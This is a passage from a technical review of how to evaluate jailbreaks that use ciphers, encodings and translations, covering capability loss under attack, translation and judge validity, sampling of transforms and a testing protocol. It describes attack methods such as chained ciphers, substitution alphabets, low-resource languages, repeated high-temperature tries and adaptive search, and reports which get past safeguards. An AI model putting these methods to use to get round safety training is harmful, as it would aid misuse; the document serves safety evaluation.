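If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in plain text and 60% in a cipher, its capability loss is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. The absolute drop is 20 percentage points. Papers report both kinds of figure, so a bare "20% loss" is ambiguous.

Harmful answers are hard to check for correctness. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology. The researchers then used eight attack methods to get past the refusals and compared the answers with those of the original models. Accuracy fell consistently across five benchmarks. According to Zhu and colleagues, the loss ranged from almost nothing for some methods to over 90% for methods in which another language model rewrites the request.

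Souly and colleagues, by contrast, rated one of these rewriting methods among the most effective they tested. Rewriting can alter a mathematics problem enough to change its answer, while a general request for advice may keep its meaning when rewritten the same way. The scoring also differs. *The Jailbreak Tax* measures whether an answer is correct, while StrongREJECT measures whether it is convincing, which a fluent but wrong answer can be.

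Zhu and colleagues tested newer models with 28 attack methods, 19 of which used ciphers. They used five benchmarks of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. For each method, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the mean loss over all five benchmarks.

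| Model | GPQA, plain | GPQA, average under attack | Mean capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues state the first and last means, and the others can be calculated from their accuracy figures. One benchmark, on planning DNA cloning, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the loss in the bottom row. Without that benchmark, the mean would be about 3.5%. It also seems small, because every plain-text score on it is a multiple of 1/33.

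Better decoding explains much of the trend. It was associated with higher task precision, and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Decoding ability therefore seems to predict the quality of an answer better than it predicts whether a model will comply.

Decoding's correlation of 0.793 with task precision leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mainly on recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the transform competes with the reasoning the question needs, but they didn't test this. The number of tokens a method added predicted the loss well (a correlation of 0.69), but the unusualness of the text did not.

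The test may understate the loss in weaker models. With four options per question, a model that can't read GPQA at all should still get about 25% right. If we subtract 25 points from each score to allow for guessing, Haiku's loss on GPQA rises from 39% to 64%, while the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking rises from 5.5% to 7.6%. Half of the prompting strategies also gave the answer options in plain text, which would help a model guess. Refusals inflate the measured loss because they count as wrong answers, so the formula treats an effect of safety training as lost ability.

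### Why safety cases should not rely on the loss

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the claim that anyone who gets past a model's safeguards will receive poor answers. Their results support this advice. As models improve, the loss in answer quality shrinks and the baseline rises. Under attack, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on average on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did in plain text.

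An average over 28 methods is also a poor guide to the method an attacker would choose. Familiar encodings such as Base64 barely reduce the stronger models' accuracy, but most of the 28 methods no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The strongest automated attack in the set got past them most of the time and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%.

These results come from one family of models and from harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Planning and carrying out a long task could be much harder under a transform. In a preliminary test of agents on 30 biology tasks, nine methods reduced the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice benchmarks. But the agents often reverted to plain text when told to work in cipher, and ROT13 lowered their scores by only 1.7%.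 A developer who wants to rely on a capability loss would need to measure it for the particular model, method and task.

### Checking that a translated request is still harmful

Scores on translated tests also depend on the quality of the translations. Al Sahili and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. In two of the sets, 978 of the 6,820 translations failed initial checks. A pilot had shown that some translators refuse harmful-looking prompts or leave out parts of a conversation. If evaluators drop these failures without reporting them, they may remove the most harmful requests from the test. After repairs, four translations were still missing, and Al Sahili and colleagues count them as missing in the collection's reported coverage of 99.94%.

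Coverage doesn't measure whether the translations are correct. Across all seven sets, 1.2% of the accepted items were still in English. Al Sahili and colleagues also had another model, Gemma 3 12B, label each version of a prompt as harmful or harmless without access to the other versions. The labels for a translation and its source matched 92.6% of the time. Of the prompts Gemma labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless in translation.

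We can't conclude that translation removed the harm from 6.7% of the requests, because Gemma labelled only 88.7% of the English prompts correctly. If its errors on the source and the translation were independent, the two labels would match only about 79% of the time, so Gemma must often make the same mistake on both. Its accuracy on translations was at most 3.5 points lower than in English, which is a rough guide to how much translation matters. Labelling English paraphrases would be a better control, because it would show how often the label changes without translation.

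How an evaluator asks the question also affects the result. When Gemma was shown each translation next to its source, it judged that 99.6% preserved the intent or the mathematical content. Nawal and colleagues found similar variation between judges. For the same Igbo requests, GPT-4.1 accepted 93.9% of the translations, GPT-4o 86.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under a stricter standard, 74.0%.

Evaluators can deal with this uncertainty by repeating the analysis on only the translations that every judge accepts. Nawal and colleagues did so with 202 of their 296 Igbo requests. Across all ten models, the rate of opening the harmful page was 27.5 points higher in Igbo than in English on the full set and 23.3 points higher on this subset, so poor translation explains little of the increase. The team also repeated the Hindi and Igbo tests on four commercial models with a different translator. The increase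 over English remained large in Igbo, at 29.7 points instead of 34.2, but fell from 4.3 points to 1.0 in Hindi. Small differences between languages may therefore depend on the translator.

Native speakers can catch problems that automated scores miss. For *Who Pays More for Safety?*, an August 2026 study of how safety training affects helpfulness, Yoon, Park and Ritter had native speakers rate 50 translated prompts in Korean and 50 in Chinese. Korean had the highest automated quality score of six languages (0.83) and Chinese the lowest (0.77), but the native speakers rated the two almost equally for preserving meaning, at 4.76 and 4.78 out of 5. Al Sahili and colleagues warn that such automated scores aren't comparable across languages and use them only to rank items within a single language.

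The most doubtful translations get the least human review. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check their requests, and Al Sahili and colleagues do not yet have verified human assessments.

### Rescoring answers in English

A judge may also misread the reply. One check is to translate replies into English and score them again. Yoon and colleagues did this for 2,700 comparisons in Chinese, Korean and Thai. In each comparison, a judge decided whether a model or a version of it with refusals removed had given the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt. The average result moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result for any one combination of language, model and benchmark moved by no more than 0.07. The correlation between the original and new scores for individual comparisons was 0.78. The averages therefore seem reliable in these languages, though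 some individual verdicts changed.

Nawal and colleagues' results for Igbo are less reassuring. They rescored translations of 163 replies to Igbo requests, and 45 labels changed. Of these, 31 went from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, raising the harmful share from 46.6% to 57.1%. The judge may have missed harm in Igbo, or the translator may have turned a broken answer into a clear one. Using a second translator didn't show which explanation was right. In a smaller sample, the original label and the labels from both translations all agreed for only 60.3% of the replies.

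Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker per language check the judge, and only in English, Chinese and Hindi. The judge's score on a five-point scale exactly matched the speaker's 85%, 81% and 78% of the time, respectively. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested models on the MultiJail requests from Deng and colleagues. They found higher agreement between GPT-5.2 and human evaluators, but only on the simpler question of whether a response was safe.

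For a language like Igbo, an evaluator should score every reply in both the original language and English, and send the disagreements to a native speaker. If no native speaker is available, the report should give both rates. A range of 46.6% to 57.1% is wide enough to hide many of the differences between languages that these tests are meant to detect.

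## How an evaluation should sample transforms

Evaluators can test only a small share of the forms in which a harmful request might reach a model, so they must generalize from a sample. The right sample depends on what they want to know. A company may want to know how safe its model is, on average, across the forms its customers use. A team that studies misuse wants to know whether someone with a given number of attempts could find a form that gets the model to comply. Researchers who study mismatched generalization want to know how well refusals carry over to forms that safety training didn't cover.

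| Aim | Forms to sample | Main result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety for ordinary users | forms people use, in proportion to their use | weighted average, plus each language separately |
| Worst case under a budget | whatever a search finds within the budget | share of requests that get a harmful answer within the budget |
| Generalization to unseen forms | a random draw from forms absent from safety training | average and spread across forms, compared with plain requests |

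The same model can score very differently depending on the aim. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in each of 19 forms and to 60% in the twentieth form, which makes up 0.1% of real traffic. The average weighted by traffic is about 1.1%, the unweighted average over the 20 forms is about 4%, and the worst case is 60%. Papers usually report the unweighted average, but it describes a wider population of forms only if the evaluators sampled the 20 at random from that population.

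An unweighted average depends on which transforms it covers. Across all seven forms in Maddula's test, including plain English, 11.7% of replies were harmful. The small models misread many of the requests in three of the forms (leetspeak, Base64 and a mixture). Without those three, the average would be 19.3%.

### How many transforms there are

An evaluator with 20 transforms can use them singly or in chains of two or three, applying each to the output of the one before. If no transform appears twice in a chain, the number of combinations is

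20 + (20 × 19) + (20 × 19 × 18) = 7,240

The order of transforms often matters. Base64 followed by ROT13 turns "cat" into "L2S0", while ROT13 followed by Base64 turns it into "cG5n". Other pairs give the same result in either order, so the number of distinct forms is somewhat below 7,240. For example, reversing the letters of "cat" and applying ROT13 produces "gnp" whichever comes first.

The space is far larger if one of the 20 is a substitution cipher that allows any rearrangement of the alphabet, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. Evaluators therefore need a sampling frame, a written rule that defines every transform they might draw and the probability of drawing each one.

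Sampling all 7,240 combinations with equal probability would be a poor choice for most purposes. Three-step chains make up 94% of them, so a random draw of 59 would have an 85% chance of including no transform used on its own. Many of the three-step chains would also be unreadable to the model.

### Dividing the frame into groups

Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The evaluator divides the frame into groups, called strata, draws transforms at random within each, and combines the results:

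overall rate = W₁ · p₁ + W₂ · p₂ + … + W_G · p_G

Here p₁ is the rate in the first group, W₁ is the weight the evaluator gives that group, and the weights sum to 1. For a test of ordinary use, the weights should be proportional to how often people write in each form. A test of generalization has no natural set of weights, so the evaluator has to choose them and explain the choice.

The evidence so far suggests several features to stratify by:

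- **Family.** Encodings, ciphers, character changes and language changes can fail for different reasons.
- **Familiarity.** Developers are more likely to have included Base64 in safety training than a newly invented cipher.
- **Decoding rate.** A low success rate means little for a form that the model can barely read.
- **Side.** Encoding both the request and the reply can have a much larger effect than encoding either one.
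- **Script and language family.** The same language can give very different results in two scripts, as Hindi did with Llama 3.1 8B.

Language needs the most careful sampling because prompts in a single language can take many forms. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists translation, transliteration, dialect, code-switching and weak coverage of low-resource languages as separate sources of weakness. A test with 20 languages in their standard written form would cover only some of these. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

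Grouping transforms by every combination of features quickly produces too many groups to fill. Four families, two levels of familiarity, three bands of decoding rate and three choices of side (request, reply or both) give 72 groups before any division by language. An evaluator who can test 60 transforms could group them by family and side only, which gives 12 groups of five, and then check that the sample covers the other features reasonably well.

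The evaluator should put transforms that the model can't decode at all in their own group, using a separate decoding check on harmless text to identify them. These transforms need only light testing, but the evaluator should keep them because the next model may be able to decode them.

### Keeping some transforms out of training

If developers know which transforms a test contains, they can train on them. A good score then shows that the model learned those transforms, but not whether it would refuse harmful requests in others. A test of generalization therefore needs transforms that were held out of safety training and development.

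Some transforms are newer to a model than others. A Caesar shift of 11 places may be missing from the training data, but a model that has learned to refuse requests in ROT13 has seen something very similar. A random substitution alphabet is newer, but it is still a familiar kind of cipher. For the hardest test, the evaluator would hold out a whole family of transforms, for example by training on encodings and ciphers and testing on respellings.

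A computer can generate new transforms on demand. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages from a prompt, creates test languages by swapping the characters of a well-documented language according to a fixed table. Researchers can reverse the swap to score the model's output. The same technique would suit safety tests, except that *Rashid*'s languages should be impossible for the model to decipher, whereas a safety test is informative only if the model can learn to read the transformed text.

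In their main experiments, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested models on harmful requests and on ordinary questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, all written in a substitution alphabet. At first, GPT-4.1 mini answered none of the ordinary questions correctly and gave no harmful answers. After fine-tuning on text in that alphabet, it answered 53% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, and gave harmful answers to 74.3% of the harmful requests. The rate for harmful requests in plain text was 13.3%.

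The fine-tuning complicates this comparison. GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful answers to plain requests before fine-tuning, so the training also weakened its refusals in plain English. The training data included some harmful examples in the new alphabet too, although Li and colleagues report that the gap can appear without them.

Teaching the alphabet through examples in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the result easier to interpret. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash's harmful rate rose from 2.3% in plain text to 43.0% in the new alphabet, while its scores on the ordinary questions fell by at most 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful rate rose from 0% to 12.0%. These results support mismatched generalization better than a test of harmful requests alone could, because the scores on ordinary questions show that the models could use the new alphabet. The size of the effect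 also differed a great deal between models.

Held-out transforms lose their value once developers learn which ones a test used. The evaluator should then move those to a public development set and draw replacements.

### How many transforms and how many requests

Suppose that 5% of the transforms in the frame defeat a model, meaning that it gives harmful answers to more than some stated share of requests under them. The chance that n random draws include at least one of these transforms is

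1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This probability first exceeds 95% at n = 59. So if none of 59 randomly drawn transforms defeats the model, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the transforms in the sampling frame would. With ten transforms and no failures, that upper bound is 26%. Lowering it to 1% requires 299 transforms with no failures.

These numbers hold only if the evaluator recognises every successful transform it tests. If a transform succeeds on 20% of requests, an evaluator who tries ten requests has an 11% chance of seeing no harmful answer and missing it. With 20 requests, that chance falls to about 1%.

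An evaluator makes the opposite error by testing many transforms and reporting the worst. If 59 transforms all have a true success rate of 10% and each is tested on 20 requests, there is a 93% chance that at least one will show a rate of 25% or more through luck alone. Evaluators should therefore retest the worst transforms on new requests and report the second result.

For an average over transforms, testing more transforms usually helps much more than testing more requests. Results under the same transform tend to be similar, because if a model can't read a cipher, it will misread most of the requests written in it. The number of independent results that would carry the same information is

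n_eff = m · k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of transforms, k is the number of requests under each, and ρ is the correlation between results under the same transform. The table assumes ρ = 0.3.

| Transforms | Requests under each | Total results | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

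If an evaluation samples only ten transforms, sending ten times as many requests adds almost nothing, because the result still depends on which ten were sampled.

The value of ρ differs between models. Handa and colleagues' results for eight ciphers imply about 0.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose success rates ranged from 2% to 66%, but only about 0.04 for GPT-4o, whose rates were closer together. Ten transforms with 100 requests each would be equivalent to about 33 independent results if ρ is 0.3, and about 200 if it is 0.04. Estimates from eight ciphers are rough, so an evaluator should run a small pilot before fixing the design.

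Results for the same request under different transforms are also correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 questions, each asked in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Accounting for the repeated questions nearly doubled it to 1.62, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same question.

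The right correction depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would treat new requests in the same ten languages should group results by request. If the claim is about new languages or ciphers, the evaluator should group results by transform. A claim about both new requests and new transforms requires both corrections.

Transforms also differ in cost. A program can apply a new cipher for almost nothing, while a new language may need translators, native speakers and a validated judge. If adding a transform costs C and adding one request under it costs c, the most efficient number of requests per transform is roughly

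k = √( (C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

With ρ = 0.3 and a transform that costs as much as 100 requests, the best number of requests per transform, k, is about 15. Even when languages are expensive to add, running hundreds of requests in each is rarely the best use of the money.

The usual 95% confidence interval can mislead with so few transforms. It is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem and works well only in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals below a few hundred data points. If an evaluator found no failures in 59 transforms, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, although the true share of failures could be close to 5%. Exact binomial intervals avoid this error.

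Miller also recommends comparing models on the same questions and analysing the difference for each question. The same approach suits comparing a plain request with its transformed version. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

### One try and many tries

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

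1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that gives harmful answers to a plain request 5% of the time has a 95% chance of giving at least one in 59 tries. If an evaluator sends a request once under each of 59 transforms and counts the attack as successful when any transform gets a harmful answer, the transforms may have contributed nothing to that success. The fair control is to send the plain request 59 times.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons between methods that had different numbers of tries. In one study, a method that varied only a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method. But the first method had 392 tries per request, and the second had one final try. With 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once on 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues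 liken such comparisons to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

As a simple control, they also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 50 times each at a very high temperature, which makes the model's output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In an earlier comparison on the same model, the best attack scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but an elaborate attack that scores 60% with 50 tries may be no better than sending the unchanged request 50 times.

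An evaluator can't convert a success rate for one try into a rate for many without knowing how success varies between requests. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, while model B always answers one request in ten and never answers the others. Both have a 10% success rate for one try, but after 20 tries A's rate is 88% and B's is still 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the temperature. The average rate for one try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

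Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. Every request succeeded at least once when they judged replies by searching for refusal phrases, but only 50% did when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. Even the 50% figure is worrying if the judge is right, but they did not check the judge against human labels, and some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

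The number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. On the model Vicuna 7B, one method led the other by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 tries and the other had one. When each had five tries, the first method trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they also changed how the first method searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

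A few tries per request are enough to estimate an average. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly, two tries per question reduce the variance of the average by a third compared with one try, and four reduce it by half. No number of tries can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. More tries are worthwhile for studying how individual requests behave. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the item response model to 61 configurations, chose ten tries after simulating responses that were all driven by a single underlying factor. The main statistical component recovered 24% of the variance with one try and 73% with ten.

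### When two success rates are comparable

A fair comparison requires matching the number of tries, but the requests and the judge matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten "harmful" requests about political activities from the set of 160. For one request, answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules. Seven others were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests, in any form, is weak evidence about safety.

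A judge can also make different mistakes under different transforms. The expected success rate is

observed rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true rate, t is the share of harmful answers the judge detects, and f is the share of other replies it wrongly marks as harmful. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both plain English and a cipher, and the judge detects 90% of harmful answers in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other replies in English and 15% in the cipher, where many are garbled, the observed rates will be 10.8% and 22.5%. The cipher seems to double the risk when it has no effect at all. A single accuracy figure for the judge would hide this, so evaluators should check the judge on a sample of replies from each kind of transform.

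The problem is severe for translation. Nguyen and colleagues tried each request in four low-resource languages on three small models. The success rate was 96.0% when judged by searching for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of 50 replies, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

### Fixed lists, generated transforms and sets of languages

Most published tests use a fixed list of transforms. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and applies 20 "mutations" to each request. Four of the mutations are ciphers or encodings, five are translations, and most of the others change the style or add an argument for complying. GPT-4o's results show why an average over such a list can mislead.

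| Form of the request | Requests GPT-4o fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Original | 30% |
| ASCII codes | 42% |
| Caesar cipher | 46% |
| Morse code | 10% |
| Atbash | 0% |

The Caesar cipher raised GPT-4o's rate by 16 points, but the average over the four encoded forms is 24.5%, lower than for the original requests. The average alone would therefore suggest that encoding makes the model slightly safer. Xie and colleagues also counted nonsense as refusal, so some of the apparent safety under Atbash probably comes from the model misunderstanding the request.

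A fixed list is easy to repeat, so it is good for tracking whether a new version of a model has got worse. But it becomes weaker evidence of generalization the longer it is public. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, used 19 of the 20 mutations two years after their release, by which time any developer could have trained on them.

Souly and colleagues standardised the requests and scoring in StrongREJECT because researchers who wrote their own benchmarks often exaggerated how well their attacks worked. They left the choice of transforms to the tester, so two StrongREJECT scores are comparable only if the transforms and the number of tries also match.

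Generated sets replace the list with rules that a program can combine. In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) found that a search guided by earlier results produced more effective combinations than random selection, and that the strongest combinations for one model rarely worked as well on others. Li and colleagues instead generated transforms to test generalization. They required each transform to be reversible, to differ from ordinary writing and standard ciphers, and to be simple enough to apply without solving a puzzle. The substitution alphabet in their main experiments only partly meets the second condition, because its table is new but substitution ciphers are very old.

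Sets of languages are harder to generate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), run by government institutes from several countries, found, as noted earlier, that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, which aimed to develop a shared way of testing models across many languages. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking.

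These ten languages come from seven families and use several scripts, a broad spread for a small set. But they are not a random sample of the world's languages, and none is as poorly resourced as Guaraní or Bashkir. The results are good evidence about these ten, but they support only weak conclusions about the hundreds of languages with much less training text.

Averages over languages hide weak spots, just as averages over ciphers do. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* illustrates this with older models' harmlessness scores in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna averaged 69.3 and scored only 18.4 in Bengali.

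Missing languages can distort the average too. In the same data, Llama 2 averaged 77.5, well above Vicuna, but it had no scores for Arabic or Bengali, two of Vicuna's three worst languages. Over the eight languages with scores for both models, Vicuna averaged 78.9, slightly higher than Llama 2.

### What developers publish

In 2025, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* examined the reports that came with 24 leading models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief suggests that large developers now treat multilingual safety as part of testing for severe risks.

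A pooled multilingual result may not reveal a weak language. If each of the seven languages in Anthropic's tests contributed equally, the pooled figure of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 could mean about 95% harmless responses in all seven, or 97% in six and 81% in the seventh. Splitting the result by language requires no extra testing. A result for ordinary translated requests also doesn't cover transliteration, code-switching or ciphers.

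### Attackers who adapt

One objection to random sampling is that attackers don't choose transforms at random. An attacker who sees that one transform nearly worked will try variations on it, and may share whatever succeeds. If only one transform in 1,000 defeats a model, 59 random draws have a 6% chance of finding it, while a guided search may find it quickly. A random sample could therefore make the model look safer than it is. Results from Doumbouya and colleagues support this objection.

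Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two uses of red teaming, search and measurement. A search can provide an "existence proof" that a failure is possible, and it can uncover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to include in a sampling frame. A measurement estimates how common failures are in a defined population. If a random sample from that population contains no failures, the evaluator can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the result depends on the searcher's skill and persistence.

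Random sampling of transforms is useful but not sufficient. For harms where one success could be catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, an evaluation should put most of its effort into searching for transforms that succeed. For questions about generalization or ordinary users, it should put most of its effort into random sampling, because examples found by search would make the average look worse than it is. In either case, it should keep the two sets of results separate.

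The random sample shows which families are weakest, so a search can start with those. If the search finds a failure in a form outside the sampling frame, the frame was too narrow, and the next test should include that form. The strongest combinations differ between models, so a list of last year's best attacks can't replace a new search.

### A protocol

The design below would suit a test of generalization to unseen forms, with a separate search for the worst case. The numbers are starting points to adjust after a pilot.

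1. State the population of transforms, the harm in question, and the success rate at which a transform counts as defeating the model.
2. Write the sampling frame as a program where possible, including chains and newly generated alphabets. For languages, list every language and script that could enter the sample.
3. Check decoding on harmless text, with the same settings as the safety test. Put forms that the model can't read or write in a separate group.
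4. Divide the remaining transforms by family and by side, which gives 12 groups, and draw five at random from each. Keep the 60 chosen transforms from anyone who trains the model.
5. Prepare 200 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each. Assign 20 random pairs to every transform, so that each pair appears under about six, and send every request three times. This produces 7,200 replies.
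6. Send all 200 pairs in plain English as well, both alone and with the instructions that accompany the transforms. Give the plain requests as many tries as the transformed ones in any comparison.
7. Score harmful answers, refusals, misunderstandings and unusable replies separately. Check the judge against people on a sample from every family.
8. Calculate intervals that allow for shared transforms and shared requests. Retest the five worst transforms on new requests.
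9. Run an adaptive search with a fixed budget, the same for every model, and report its results separately.

If ρ is 0.3, the 1,200 combinations of transform and harmful request in step 5 provide about as much information as 180 independent results. If the true success rate is 20%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The margin for any one transform is much wider, so evaluators can use this design to describe the population of transforms and flag suspicious ones, but not to rank all 60.

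A test of safety for ordinary users would replace steps 2 to 4 with a sample of the languages, scripts and respellings that people use. The sample should include more requests in small languages than current traffic does, because traffic may understate demand for them if people avoid languages the model handles badly.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret the result or compare it with another:

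- the population, the sampling frame, the weights, and how many transforms the evaluator drew from each group
- whether each transform applied to the request, the reply or both, and whether it was new to the developers
- the model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning budget, length limit and any filters
- the number of tries per request and the rule for combining them, with success rates for one try and for the full budget
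- decoding rates, and the counts of all four outcomes for every transform
- refusals of harmless requests under the same transforms
- results for plain requests with the same instructions and number of tries
- the average, the spread between transforms and the retested worst case, with intervals based on the number of transforms
- results for each language and script, including those with missing data
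- the judge's error rates for each family of transforms
- the budget and stopping rule of any adaptive search

The exact rules of successful transforms could help attackers, so an evaluator can publish the rates for each family and share the rules only with the developer and other trusted testers. This also keeps the held-out transforms usable for longer.
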